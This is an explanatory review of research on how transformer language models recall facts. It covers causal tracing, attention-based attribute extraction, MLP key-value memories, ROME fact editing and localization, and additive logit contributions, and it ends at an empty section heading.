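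*Relation Also Knows* (2024) repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the relation instead of the subject. Nearly all of the effect came from the last relation token. This suggests that the model gathers the relation in one place, but the setup partly guarantees this result. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", the last relation token is also the final position, where restoring a vector from a late layer always brings back the answer.

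There is better evidence that the final position holds the relation separately from the subject. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) reports that earlier researchers isolated the relation information at that position and transplanted it into other prompts.

### Step three: attribute extraction

Geva and colleagues then applied the output step to what attention adds at the final position in each layer. They counted an extraction event whenever the top-ranked word matched the model's eventual answer. Attention had at least one such event for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for MLP outputs.

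They repeated the count while blocking attention from the final position to various parts of the prompt:

| What the final position could not attend to | Prompts with extraction, GPT-2 | Prompts with extraction, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Everything outside the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Everything except the subject's last token and the final position | 44.4% | 34.8% |

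Extraction clearly depends on attention to the subject. The results in the last row differ between the two models. In GPT-2, blocking attention to everything except the end of the name and the final position worked better than blocking attention to everything outside the subject. This supports the idea that these two positions carry most of the information that matters, but in GPT-J the same comparison went the other way.

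At this stage, the attention heads select one association from the many in the subject's vector, rather than passing on its top-ranked word. In GPT-2, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that vector, but first in the attention output.

Attention heads may also supply part of the fact. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2, the parameters of at least one head directly linked a subject token to the answer. One head in layer 36, for example, linked "Korean" with "Seoul" and "Norwegian" with "Oslo". The term "extraction" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that the complete answer is already present at the subject.

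Experiments by Hochman and colleagues support the claim that the model reads from the name after enrichment. When they let enrichment finish and then replaced the name's vectors with those of a different subject, Llama and Qwen both lost the right answer in over 99% of cases. But on many prompts, other positions must also have read from the name before enrichment was complete. When the researchers supplied the finished vectors to the later layers and a different subject's vectors to the earlier ones, Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.1%.

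### One prompt, layer by layer

Geva and colleagues use "Beats Music is owned by" as an example, which GPT-2 completes with "Apple". Their measurements on this prompt and their averages over the whole dataset give the following sequence for the 48 layers:

1. **Start.** The model looks up an embedding for each token. "Music" on its own could refer to anything musical, so attention has to bring in information from "Beats" before the model can identify the company.
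2. **Layers 1–20.** MLPs enrich the vector at the end of the name. One of the strongest contributions in layer 20 favours the words "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "cloud". "Owned" comes later in the sentence, so the model can't have picked "Apple" here in response to the question.
3. **The same early layers, at "by".** The word "owned" influences the answer directly only in the first few layers. After that, the final position seems to have absorbed what the prompt asks for.
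4. **Up to about layer 32.** The subject's tokens remain important until roughly two thirds of the way through the model, on average over the dataset. During this time, attention heads at "by" read from the name and raise the score of "Apple".
5. **Layer 48.** Virtually all the influence on the answer now lies in the vector at "by", and the output step turns it into a high probability for "Apple".

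Steps 3 and 4 rely partly on estimates from slopes, which agree with other evidence. Two thirds of the way through the model's 48 layers is layer 32, where Meng and colleagues found that attention at the final position had its largest effect in the same model. The paper doesn't identify the heads that moved "Apple" in this particular prompt, so that part of step 4 is an inference from the general pattern.

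### When the relation comes before the subject

"Beats Music is owned by" puts the subject first, while "The capital of France is" puts most of the relation first. In the second prompt, the model could in principle select the answer at "France", and attention would then do little more than copy it.

Geva and colleagues compared prompts that put the subject first with prompts that put the relation first. Subject information reached the final position in the same range of layers in both. Blocking the relation did more damage when the relation came first, and the damage was spread over more layers. They attribute this difference to the first position in the text, which the models need regardless of its content and which belongs to the relation in these prompts.

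Other researchers have found a less tidy sequence:

- *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) compared a subject-first template with relation-first ones such as "Tell me that the <relation> of <subject> is". The relation still took effect before the subject, but the gap was much less clear.
- In *Paths Not Taken* (2025), blocking either the subject or the relation did the most damage in the same range, layers 10–20. This held for both English and non-English prompts.
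- Hochman and colleagues found no strong effect of word order on enrichment. It ended later in subject-first prompts in Llama but not in Qwen, and they had few such prompts.

The process therefore seems to have much the same parts for both word orders, but the claim that the relation arrives first is less certain for prompts like the one about France. None of these comparisons shows whether the vector at "France" holds a narrower set of facts when "capital of" comes before it.

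### Names and answers of several tokens

Enrichment usually happens at the end of a name because the model reads from left to right. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) points out that the model can't add facts about Seattle at "Space", because the next word might not be "Needle".

Researchers disagree about whether the last token then represents the whole entity. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) argues against this assumption, based on attempts to recover full names from internal vectors. A name such as "Mandelbrot", which splits into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", is hard to recover from the vector at "t". A name's frequency in the training data affected recovery more than its number of tokens.

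A vector can contain facts about a person without containing the spelling of their name. Hochman and colleagues tried to read the full name from the layers leading to the answer. They found a layer where this worked in only 12.9% of cases for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen, although the models answered all of these prompts correctly. So it's safer to say that the last token carries what the model needs for the answer than that it carries the entire entity.

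Most experiments score only the first token of an answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also examined the later tokens. When a model correctly recalled a fact several tokens long, the first token needed more layers than the later ones, and more than a one-token answer. We would expect this if the model does most of the retrieval before it writes the first token, and that token then makes the rest much easier to predict, as "New" does for "York". When the recalled fact was wrong, answers of several tokens did not need more layers on average than one-token answers. The paper suggests that wrong facts take less effort to produce, but this is only a hypothesis.

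A question can also have several correct answers, as when a model is asked to list cities in a country. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) found that the models they studied raise the scores of all the answers at each step, then lower the scores of those already given. Attention brings in information about the subject and MLPs promote the answers, much as they do when the model recalls a single fact. Attention to the earlier answers then suppresses them, and MLPs strengthen the suppression.

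### Reading the relation in newer models

In an April 2026 study, Popovič and Färber asked which internal vectors reveal the relation a model is about to complete. They tested the chat versions of Qwen3 4B and three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The model had to fill in blanks in a sentence, such as one about the Bollywood actor Jackie Shroff and his child Tiger Shroff. Just before the model wrote the second name, the researchers recorded what each attention head added to the residual stream. They trained probes on these contributions to identify the relation (here "child").

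The probes chose among five relations, with five training examples of each, and were right 90–91% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Probes on the combined attention output were right only 75% of the time in Qwen and 84–87% in the Llama models. Adding the heads' outputs together seems to make the information harder to read than it is from the heads separately.

When the probes could use only what the heads had brought from the last token of the first name, accuracy fell to about 65%. Most of the readable information about the relation therefore came from elsewhere in the text, as the standard account predicts. Accuracy was still far above chance, though. The sentence with its blanks came before the name, so the name's vector could already reflect the relation. The type of subject may also indicate the relation.

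The task was harder with 16 relations, and average F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, fell to 67–72 out of 100. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 99 for "constellation" but only 40 for "part of". Probes made more false alarms for relations with many possible answers and for relations whose subjects and answers are also linked in other ways. They were more precise when their evidence came from fewer heads.

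The researchers also traced each probe's decisions back to words in the prompt. For the relation "crosses", for instance, the most important words included "crosses" and "bridge". Only 5–8% of the errors fitted a pattern in which the probe relied on such typical vocabulary.

The study extends the evidence on relation propagation to newer models and more varied sentences, but it doesn't show which heads the models need, because Popovič and Färber didn't remove or patch any. They state that their scores explain the probe's decision rather than the model's computation.

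### Gaps in the account

The three steps explain where information goes better than how the model selects it. An attention head at "is" has to pick out the capital from a vector that also contains the language, the currency and the continent. Knockout experiments show that the head needs both the subject and the relation, but they don't show what calculation combines them. In nearly a third of the GPT-2 prompts, no single attention output ranked the answer first. In those cases, the answer may come from several smaller contributions, as *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) proposes.

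The choice of prompts may also make recall look more uniform than it is. Much of the evidence comes from correct completions of prompts in Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) questions whether all such completions involve recall. If the word "performing" in a prompt is enough to suggest a piano, a correct answer about a pianist is weak evidence that the model knows what that pianist plays, and averages over such a dataset mix recall with good guesses.

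Researchers have tested the account much more thoroughly on sentence completion than on chat. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions. Restoring vectors had an effect in nearly the same places in both versions, with correlations of at least 0.98. The chat version therefore probably still uses the same mechanism, but the test used statements that already contained the answer. Popovič and Färber used chat prompts, but with blanks to fill in. They also cite work by Yiqun Wang and colleagues (2025) on real-world questions, which found successive stages of recall in attention heads and MLPs.

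In a chat question, the steps can happen at different positions than in a plain completion. When asked "What is the capital of France?", the model has read both the subject and the relation before its turn starts, and it predicts the first word of its reply from a formatting marker instead of from "is". If it replies with "Paris" alone, the relation and the fact both have to reach that marker. If it begins "The capital of France is", it has turned the question into a sentence completion. But "France" now occurs twice, and the heads at "is" could read from either occurrence. Experiments on plain completions can't show which occurrence the heads use, because the name normally occurs only once in them.

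## How are facts stored, and is each one kept in a single place?

The prompt "The capital of France is" doesn't contain the word "Paris", so the fact has to come from the model's parameters. The most widely cited account places such facts in the MLPs, which would work as a kind of lookup table. A newer account places them in the embeddings and says the MLPs only select the right one. On either account, it remains an open question whether each fact has its own location that someone could find, edit or delete.

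### MLPs as key-value memories

An MLP's output is W₂ · σ(W₁ · x), where x is the vector it reads. Written out unit by unit, this is a sum:

**MLP(x) = σ(x · k₁) v₁ + σ(x · k₂) v₂ + …**

Each k is a row of W₁ and each v is a column of W₂. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call the rows keys, the columns values, and each pair a memory. The better x matches a key, the larger the multiple of the corresponding value that the MLP adds to the residual stream. (Attention also has keys and values, but the model computes those afresh for every text. The ones here are fixed parameters.)

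Suppose a vector's four numbers stand for France, Italy, Paris and Rome, and the vector at "France" is (2, 0, 0, 0). One memory has the key (1, 0, 0, 0) and the value (0, 0, 1.5, 0). Another has the key (0, 1, 0, 0) and the value (0, 0, 0, 1.5). The first key matches with a strength of 2 and the second with 0, so the MLP adds (0, 0, 3, 0). The new vector, (2, 0, 3, 0), represents both France and Paris.

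The formula holds for any MLP, even an untrained one, so it can't show that individual memories mean anything. To test whether they do, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 memories in each layer. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in layer 1 responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to passages about TV shows. The standard was fairly loose, because a pattern had to occur in only three of the 25 passages and only one person judged each key.

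The values were harder to interpret. The researchers translated each value into a ranked list of words and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the passage that best matched the key. In layers 1–10, the two words almost never matched. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still leaves most values unexplained.

A layer's output also rarely comes from a single memory. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top word for the layer's whole output was not the top word of any individual memory. An MLP could therefore promote "Paris" through the combined output of hundreds of memories, even if "Paris" is not the top word of any of them. These experiments tested ordinary next-word prediction, so they don't show that any memory stores the capital of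 France.

Researchers still use this approach. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula and, as its title indicates, compares these memories with the features that a separately trained network extracts. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) instead build MLPs that store a chosen list of facts. This proves that an MLP can work as a fact table, but a trained model may store facts in another way.

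### Embeddings that already contain the attributes

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a solution for a small artificial problem. There are N subjects and R relations, and each relation pairs every subject with a different attribute from a shared pool of N. The pairings are random, so a model can't work out one fact from the others. A single-layer transformer receives a subject and a relation and must output the attribute.

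In the proposed solution, the subject's embedding already contains all R answers, each in its own block of numbers. For France, one block would stand for "Paris", another for "French" and another for "euro". The MLP only has to let through the block that the relation asks for. A simple gate can do this:

**output = max(0, z + g − 1)**

Here z is a number between 0 and 1 from one of the blocks, and g is 1 if the relation requires that block and 0 if it doesn't. The output is z if g = 1, and 0 if g = 0.

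The paper proves that embeddings of length 6R log N + 1 are enough to recall every fact, with an MLP whose width also grows as R log N. Each doubling of the number of subjects adds a fixed amount to the embedding length, so going from a thousand subjects to a million roughly doubles the length.

This saves computation, because fetching a row from a table takes far fewer operations than running a very wide MLP. But every subject still needs its own embedding, so the embedding table grows with the number of subjects, and the total number of parameters is similar to that of a lookup table in the MLP.

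The researchers then trained such models on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations to see whether training finds this solution. With embeddings of 128 numbers or more, the models learned every fact. In a control experiment, they kept the subjects' embeddings at random values, so the other parameters had to store the facts. Learning 16 relations then required embeddings of at least 512 numbers. A transformer can evidently store facts either way, but it needs less space when training can change the embeddings.

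The most direct test of the MLP's role was to give it new facts:

1. The researchers trained a model and fitted, for each relation, a linear map that reads the attribute from the subject's embedding.
2. They froze the model and drew new random pairings of subjects and attributes.
3. They used the linear maps in reverse to calculate embeddings that encode the new attributes.
4. They asked the frozen model about the new facts.

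The model answered with what the paper calls "substantial accuracy", without further training. An MLP that had only memorized the old pairs couldn't have done this.

Models with too little space also make mistakes that fit the account. With 16 relations and embeddings of 24–48 numbers, 78–84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, like answering "French" when asked for the capital of France. The rate expected by chance is 0.37%.

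The evidence from real language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the answer's row in the unembedding matrix from the vector at the end of the subject's name. The probes did best about three quarters of the way through the layers, where they ranked the right answer first for 53–55% of the Wikipedia facts that the models knew. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 14–18% of the time. The embeddings carried some of this information, but considerably less. The researchers acknowledge that these results are only correlations.

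Most names span several tokens, so "Angela Merkel" has no single embedding that could hold her native language. Some layers must first assemble that information in one vector, through subject enrichment. The two accounts are therefore easier to reconcile in a real model than in the artificial one, since lower MLPs may load the attributes into the vector and later components may only select among them. For a one-token name such as "France", it is unclear how much information about the country the embedding already holds.

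### Athletes and their sports

In 2023, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind tried to work out completely how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They used 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

They found that attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the position of the surname. The MLPs in layers 2–6 then turn the combined names into a vector that represents the sport, and a head in layer 16 plays the main part in carrying the sport to the final position.

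The researchers tested this explanation by simplifying the model. When they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with one linear formula, taken from the weights of that head, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They then also removed the text before the name and the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards. Accuracy was still 85% with the MLPs up to layer 6, and up to 94% with more layers, compared with about 33% for guessing. The model's processing of the name alone was therefore largely enough to identify the sport, before any question about sport appeared.

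The remaining stack of five MLPs maps names to sports. It can't just add up clues from the first name and the surname, because it has to link Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan to basketball without also linking every Michael Duncan to it.

Google DeepMind tested two explanations. In the first, single MLP units recognize full names, and each unit writes out everything the model knows about the people it recognizes. Three results contradicted this:

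- Cutting the connections between the MLPs damaged recall, so the layers build on one another's results.
- The units that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. Among nine facts, only the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics showed a moderate correlation.
- The units that feed the layer-16 head did only a minority of the work of combining the names. By the researchers' measure, the median share was 23%. Earlier units had done much of the rest.

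In the second explanation, early MLPs scramble each name into a unique code, so that people with the same first name no longer look alike, and later MLPs look up the code. If the early layers only scrambled names, a probe couldn't read the sport from their output, but the probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The MLPs did separate similar names more strongly than randomly shuffled versions of the same MLPs, so a weaker version of this explanation may be right, though the researchers concluded that it is very hard to disprove.

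One unit in layer 5 did respond more to baseball players than to other athletes, and removing it made the model noticeably worse at predicting baseball. On Wikipedia text, however, the unit also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping", so even this unit doesn't appear to stand for baseball alone.

There may be little more to find, because no rule leads from the name Tim Duncan to basketball. The model has to memorize each athlete separately, and training doesn't reward storing these facts in a way that people can read. The data also covered only 1,500 athletes, far too few to work out what each of the roughly 51,000 units in the five MLPs does.

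### Relations as linear maps

It was easier to explain how the model reads the sport than how it looks it up, because a single linear formula was enough. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez and colleagues tested whether such formulas work for other relations:

**final vector ≈ W · s + b**

Here s is the subject's vector at an intermediate layer, and the model predicts the answer from the final vector. W and b are the same for every subject. The researchers estimated them from a few example facts, using slopes much as the Jacobian lens does. They then compared the formula's answers with GPT-J's on other subjects.

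The formula predicted GPT-J's answers well for most relations. But for the chief executives of companies, no linear method matched the model's answers more than 6% of the time, although the model gave the right name for 69 companies.

This helps to locate the facts. A formula fitted to a few other countries can't contain the capital of France. If it gives "Paris" for France, s must already contain the information that singles out Paris, so the model must have loaded it by that layer. The failure for chief executives is harder to interpret. Hernandez and colleagues think the model decodes these names in a more complicated, nonlinear way. But s could also contain only part of the fact, with later layers supplying the rest.

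### Editing a fact where tracing doesn't find it

If a fact sits in a particular MLP, changing that MLP should change the fact. Meng and colleagues, whose causal tracing pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) on this basis. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it works roughly as follows:

1. Record the pattern of unit activations, k, that the chosen MLP computes at the end of "Eiffel Tower".
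2. Search for an output vector, v, that would make the model answer "Rome".
3. Change W₂, the MLP's second matrix, so that k now produces v.

The simplest change that does this is:

**new W₂ = W₂ + (v − W₂ · k) · kᵀ ÷ (kᵀ · k)**

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v, and the output for any activation pattern at right angles to k stays the same. ROME adjusts the formula using the patterns of many other subjects, so that the edit disturbs those subjects less. The "key" k is the pattern across the whole layer, so the method doesn't assume that the fact belongs to one unit.

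Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing shows where to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLPs around a given layer and the success of an edit at that layer:

**edit success = (p after − p before) ÷ (1 − p before)**

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises it from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.90.

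At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Many facts seemed to be in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the usual editing range, but edits within that range still worked on them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

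The percentages exaggerate the mismatch. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Because nearly every edit succeeded, there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at the last layer. But the high scores are themselves a problem for localization, because if each fact sat in one layer, edits to the others should usually fail.

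One possible defence is that the edit leaves the old fact in place and adds a stronger signal for the new one. Consistent with this, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* that ROME puts the new information mainly into the edited layer, and attention heads then carry it to the final position. An edit could then succeed at many layers, as long as later heads still read from the subject.

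Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the editing task that should suit localization better, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing results were related to editing success in only one variant. In that variant, which closely resembles tracing, they added noise to the subject and trained the layer to restore the correct answer. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

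Tracing measures which internal vectors carry information in one run, and editing measures which parameters someone can change to alter the answer. Neither directly measures which parameters originally supplied the fact.

### Several paths to one answer

Hochman and colleagues offer an explanation for the mismatch. If the model needs several steps to build a usable vector for a name, an edit at any necessary step could change the answer, wherever the rest of the fact is. Their 2026 study looks for these steps. They illustrate the search with "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German":

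1. **Lock.** As in their measurement of enrichment, they find the earliest layer after which the name's vectors can stay fixed without changing the answer. This layer, 9 in the illustration, is the upper limit of the search.
2. **Prepare a contrast.** They run the same prompt with "Bill Gates", which gives "English", and save his vectors at every layer.
3. **Isolate.** They feed Merkel's embeddings directly into a higher layer, and the layers in between receive Gates's vectors. If the input goes straight to layer 5, the model answers "English", so this jump is too long. If it goes to layer 4, the model answers "German", so the model can do without Merkel's vectors in the layers below.
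4. **Repeat.** They take the output of layer 4 and look for the longest jump that still works, which leads to layer 8. They continue until locking the latest vector gives the right answer.

The layers that remain form a path. The researchers then repeated the search without the upper limit from step 1, to see whether deeper layers could do the same job. The two searches gave these results:

| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
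|---|---|---|
| Average length of the primary path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The great majority of paths contained several layers. So for most facts, no single layer was enough to turn the name into a vector the model could use to answer. Many facts also had a second set of layers, usually deeper in the model, that could produce such a vector.

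For about a third of the prompts in each model, the researchers could also join the beginning of the primary path to the end of the alternative one, and the model would still answer correctly. This redundancy resembles the hydra effect, in which later components compensate for a missing one, but it occurs at the subject's name.

The study's title calls retrieval "non-contiguous", which fits Qwen better than Llama. Two thirds of Llama's primary paths skipped no layers. Retrieving most facts in Llama therefore seems to require nearly the whole block of early layers, while Qwen more often retrieves facts without some of them.

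A skipped layer may still do something in a normal run, because the test shows only that the model can answer without that layer's work on the correct name. To check whether the misleading vectors from Bill Gates distorted the search, the researchers repeated it, giving the skipped layers Merkel's latest vector instead. The lengths of the primary paths barely changed, but Llama's alternative paths now ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9. The depth of the alternative paths therefore depends partly on the method.

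The researchers don't know whether the model uses the alternative paths in a normal run or whether they are leftovers from training. Their search tried only some combinations of layers, so there may be more paths than they found.

### What it can mean for a fact to be "in" a layer

Most facts are probably stored in the parameters of more than one layer. Pythia needed several MLPs that build on one another to recall a sport, and most of the paths in Llama and Qwen contained several layers. Successfully editing a fact in one layer doesn't show that the fact is stored only there, because such edits work in nearly every layer.

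A weaker claim is that the fact becomes available by layer 6. This claim is about the vector rather than the parameters, and locking tests it directly. We can say at which layer an answer becomes available without claiming that this layer stored it.

Defenders of localization can also still argue that a particular region is mainly responsible for recalling a fact. Causal tracing, the athlete study and the search for paths all point to the early or middle layers at the end of the subject's name, and the first two point specifically to MLPs. The size of the region seems to differ between models. Yao and colleagues found that factual knowledge was spread over attention heads and MLPs in many layers of GPT-2 Medium and Large, but the important components were more concentrated in TinyLlama, a small model with a newer architecture.

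Yao and colleagues also looked for smaller sets of connections that could recall a type of fact on their own. In GPT-2 Medium, less than 10% of the connections preserved over 70% of the original performance. This is some evidence for localization, but they counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the model's top ten words. A set of connections that only made common languages more likely could do quite well on questions about a country's official language.

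Changes during training give some further support to the idea that MLPs are the more permanent store. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked the components that OLMo-7B, an open model, uses for factual questions as training progressed. MLPs kept their roles more consistently than attention heads. Of the heads involved only in particular facts at either the last intermediate snapshot or the end of training, just 20% were fact-specific at both. However, that snapshot came after 838 billion of the 2,731 billion training tokens, so the heads still had more than two thirds of training in which to change.

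A fact stored across several layers could still depend on a particular set of parameters, even if that set is large and overlaps with those of other facts. This makes the fact harder to delete than to overwrite, because an edit can succeed by adding a strong enough signal in one place, while a reliable deletion would have to disable every path the model could use to recall it.

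## How do separate contributions combine into one answer?

Many components can each supply part of a fact, and the model combines their outputs mostly by addition. Every head and MLP adds a positive or negative amount to the logit of every word, including "Paris". The sum can therefore rank "Paris" first even if no single component's contribution does.

### Four contributions to "Italy"

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component adds. To find out how much a head raises "Italy", researchers take the dot product of its output with the row for "Italy" in the unembedding matrix:

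**logit of "Italy" = (w · o₁ + w · o₂ + w · o₃ + …) ÷ s**

Here w is the row for "Italy", the o's are the outputs of the separate components, and s is the factor by which the model rescales the final vector. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. *Summing Up the Facts* uses this to split each head's contribution into a part from the subject and a part from the relation.

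The paper mainly studies Pythia 2.8B, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". At the final position, it finds four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "country of" and raise the names of many countries, with no preference for Italy.
- Mixed heads attend to both. They raise countries in general, but "Italy" more than the others.
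- MLPs also raise many countries without favouring the right one, and they cover a wider range than any single head.

The logits in this table are invented, but they follow the same pattern. The last column treats the four words as the whole vocabulary.

| Source | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" | "France" | Probability of "Italy" from this source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
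| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 30% |
| Mixed heads | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 43% |
| MLPs | 1.2 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 28% |
| Total | 6.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 85% |

Each source gives "Italy" less than half of the probability, and three of the four rank another word higher. "Italy" still clearly ranks first in the total because it is the only word that both the subject and the relation support.

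Adding logits has the same effect as multiplying odds. The subject heads alone make "Italy" 7.4 times as probable as "Spain". The relation heads multiply this ratio by 0.9, the mixed heads by 2.2 and the MLPs by 0.9, which gives a final ratio of about 13.

*Summing Up the Facts* calls a computation additive if several components directly raise the right answer's score, they differ in which other words they raise, and their sum favours the right answer more reliably than any single component does. The paper illustrates this with a test for divisibility by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score of every even number, another adds 1 to the score of every multiple of 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5 from every score. Neither circuit checks for divisibility by 6, but only multiples of 6 end up with a score above zero.

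Some of the best evidence that the model adds separate contributions together comes from heads that promote wrong answers. A subject head in Pythia raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the question is which country he is from. Relation heads hardly depend on the subject, and when the researchers patched the most important ones, performance did not fall on average. Other facts about the right subject and answers for the wrong subjects also rank high in the model's final output, as we would expect from such a sum.

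The computation isn't purely additive, because how strongly a subject head attends to the subject can depend on the relation. The question therefore still influences which facts contribute to the answer. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Direct logit attribution also doesn't measure the effects a component has through later layers. The dataset was small and hand-written, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten words.

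An experiment with a small model offers some further support for separate contributions from the subject and the relation. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on invented facts about 256 subjects, with eight types of attribute. The model learned to predict the right type of attribute first and the exact attribute later. They then tested it on lists equivalent to "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon", where only the examples indicate the relation, and its accuracy was close to zero. After further training on such lists with half of the subjects, the model could also complete them for the other half. It had already learned the facts about those subjects, so it only had to learn a new way to select which one to retrieve. The experiment doesn't test whether the model adds the contributions together.

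Recall through these heads also works in only one direction. A head that extracts "Italy" from the vector at "Colosseum" does not help the model recall the Colosseum from Italy. *Summing Up the Facts* suggests that this partly explains the "reversal curse", the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail at "B is A", but describes its evidence as indirect.

### An MLP that works like a function

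In the Colosseum example, attention heads deliver the answer itself, "Italy". *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) describes a different sequence, in which heads carry the country's name to the final position and an MLP turns it into the capital. The paper compares this to applying a function, get_capital(France) = Paris, an idea from earlier work by Merullo and colleagues.

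Their main experiments used 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is" and GPT-2 small, whose 12 layers they number from 0 to 11. They found these steps:

1. In layer 9, one head attends mainly to "France" and copies the name to "is". The logit lens now shows "France" at that position. A head in layer 10 does much the same.
2. The MLP in layer 9 makes the name stand out. The researchers approximated the MLP's output as a weighted sum of the head outputs and the incoming vector, plus a constant vector b. The copying head had a weight of +0.08, and most of the other heads had negative weights, down to −0.64.
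3. The MLP in layer 10 moves the vector away from "France" and towards "Paris". "Paris" is now more probable than "France".

In step 2, a weight of 0.08 means that the MLP adds only 8% to the copying head's contribution. The name stands out mainly because the MLP cancels part of what the other heads wrote.

The logit lens would not have revealed step 3. When the researchers applied it to the output of the layer-10 MLP, both "France" and "Paris" had a probability of about zero. They then looked only at the plane containing the directions for the two words, where the MLP's output pointed roughly from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.361 (1 would be an exact match). The constant b pointed almost exactly that way, with a similarity of 0.946.

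As an ordinary regression constant, b is the same for every prompt, so it can't contain a separate capital for each country. It can lower the logits of countries and raise those of capitals in general, which may be enough to put the right capital first. Suppose the logits before the MLP are 4 for "France", 3 for "Paris" and 1 for "Rome", and the MLP subtracts 2 from every country and adds 2 to every capital. The new logits are 2, 5 and 3, so "Paris" now ranks first.

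If this reading is right, some earlier step must have put "Paris" ahead of "Rome". The copying head in layer 9 is a good candidate, because Lv and colleagues found that it also promotes correct capitals, in some cases even when it receives only the country's embedding. Their account would then be quite close to the additive one, with the MLP favouring the right type of answer and other components supplying the particular capital.

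Lv and colleagues found similar mechanisms for products and their developers, and in models as large as Llama 2 7B. However, they warn that each MLP must be examined separately, and they don't claim that b always points from the subject to the answer.

### Lower confidence in the last layer

The same paper reports that the final layer makes the right answer less probable. Most attention heads in that layer attend to the first position in the text and add common tokens such as "and", "a" and the full stop. The MLP then pushes the vector towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how often they occur in training data. When Lv and colleagues blocked attention to the first position and subtracted the MLP's constant vector, the average probability of the right capital in GPT-2 small rose from 5.53% to 25.93%.

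They explain this as protection against overconfidence. The training loss for a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose "Paris" is the next token in 80% of similar texts and "a" in the other 20%. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.50. If it gives "Paris" 99%, the average loss rises to 0.93, because the loss is very large whenever the next token is "a".

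A low probability for "Paris" can therefore have causes other than uncertainty about the capital. Without examples in the prompt, the models in the study often favoured a "safe" continuation such as "not" after "The capital of France is". When examples showed the expected format, the drop in the last layer was smaller.

Lv and colleagues call this mechanism universal, but they tested it only on models from 2023 and earlier. Removing it would likely also raise the probability of confident wrong answers, so the increase to 25.93% isn't evidence that the model would answer more questions correctly.

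### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

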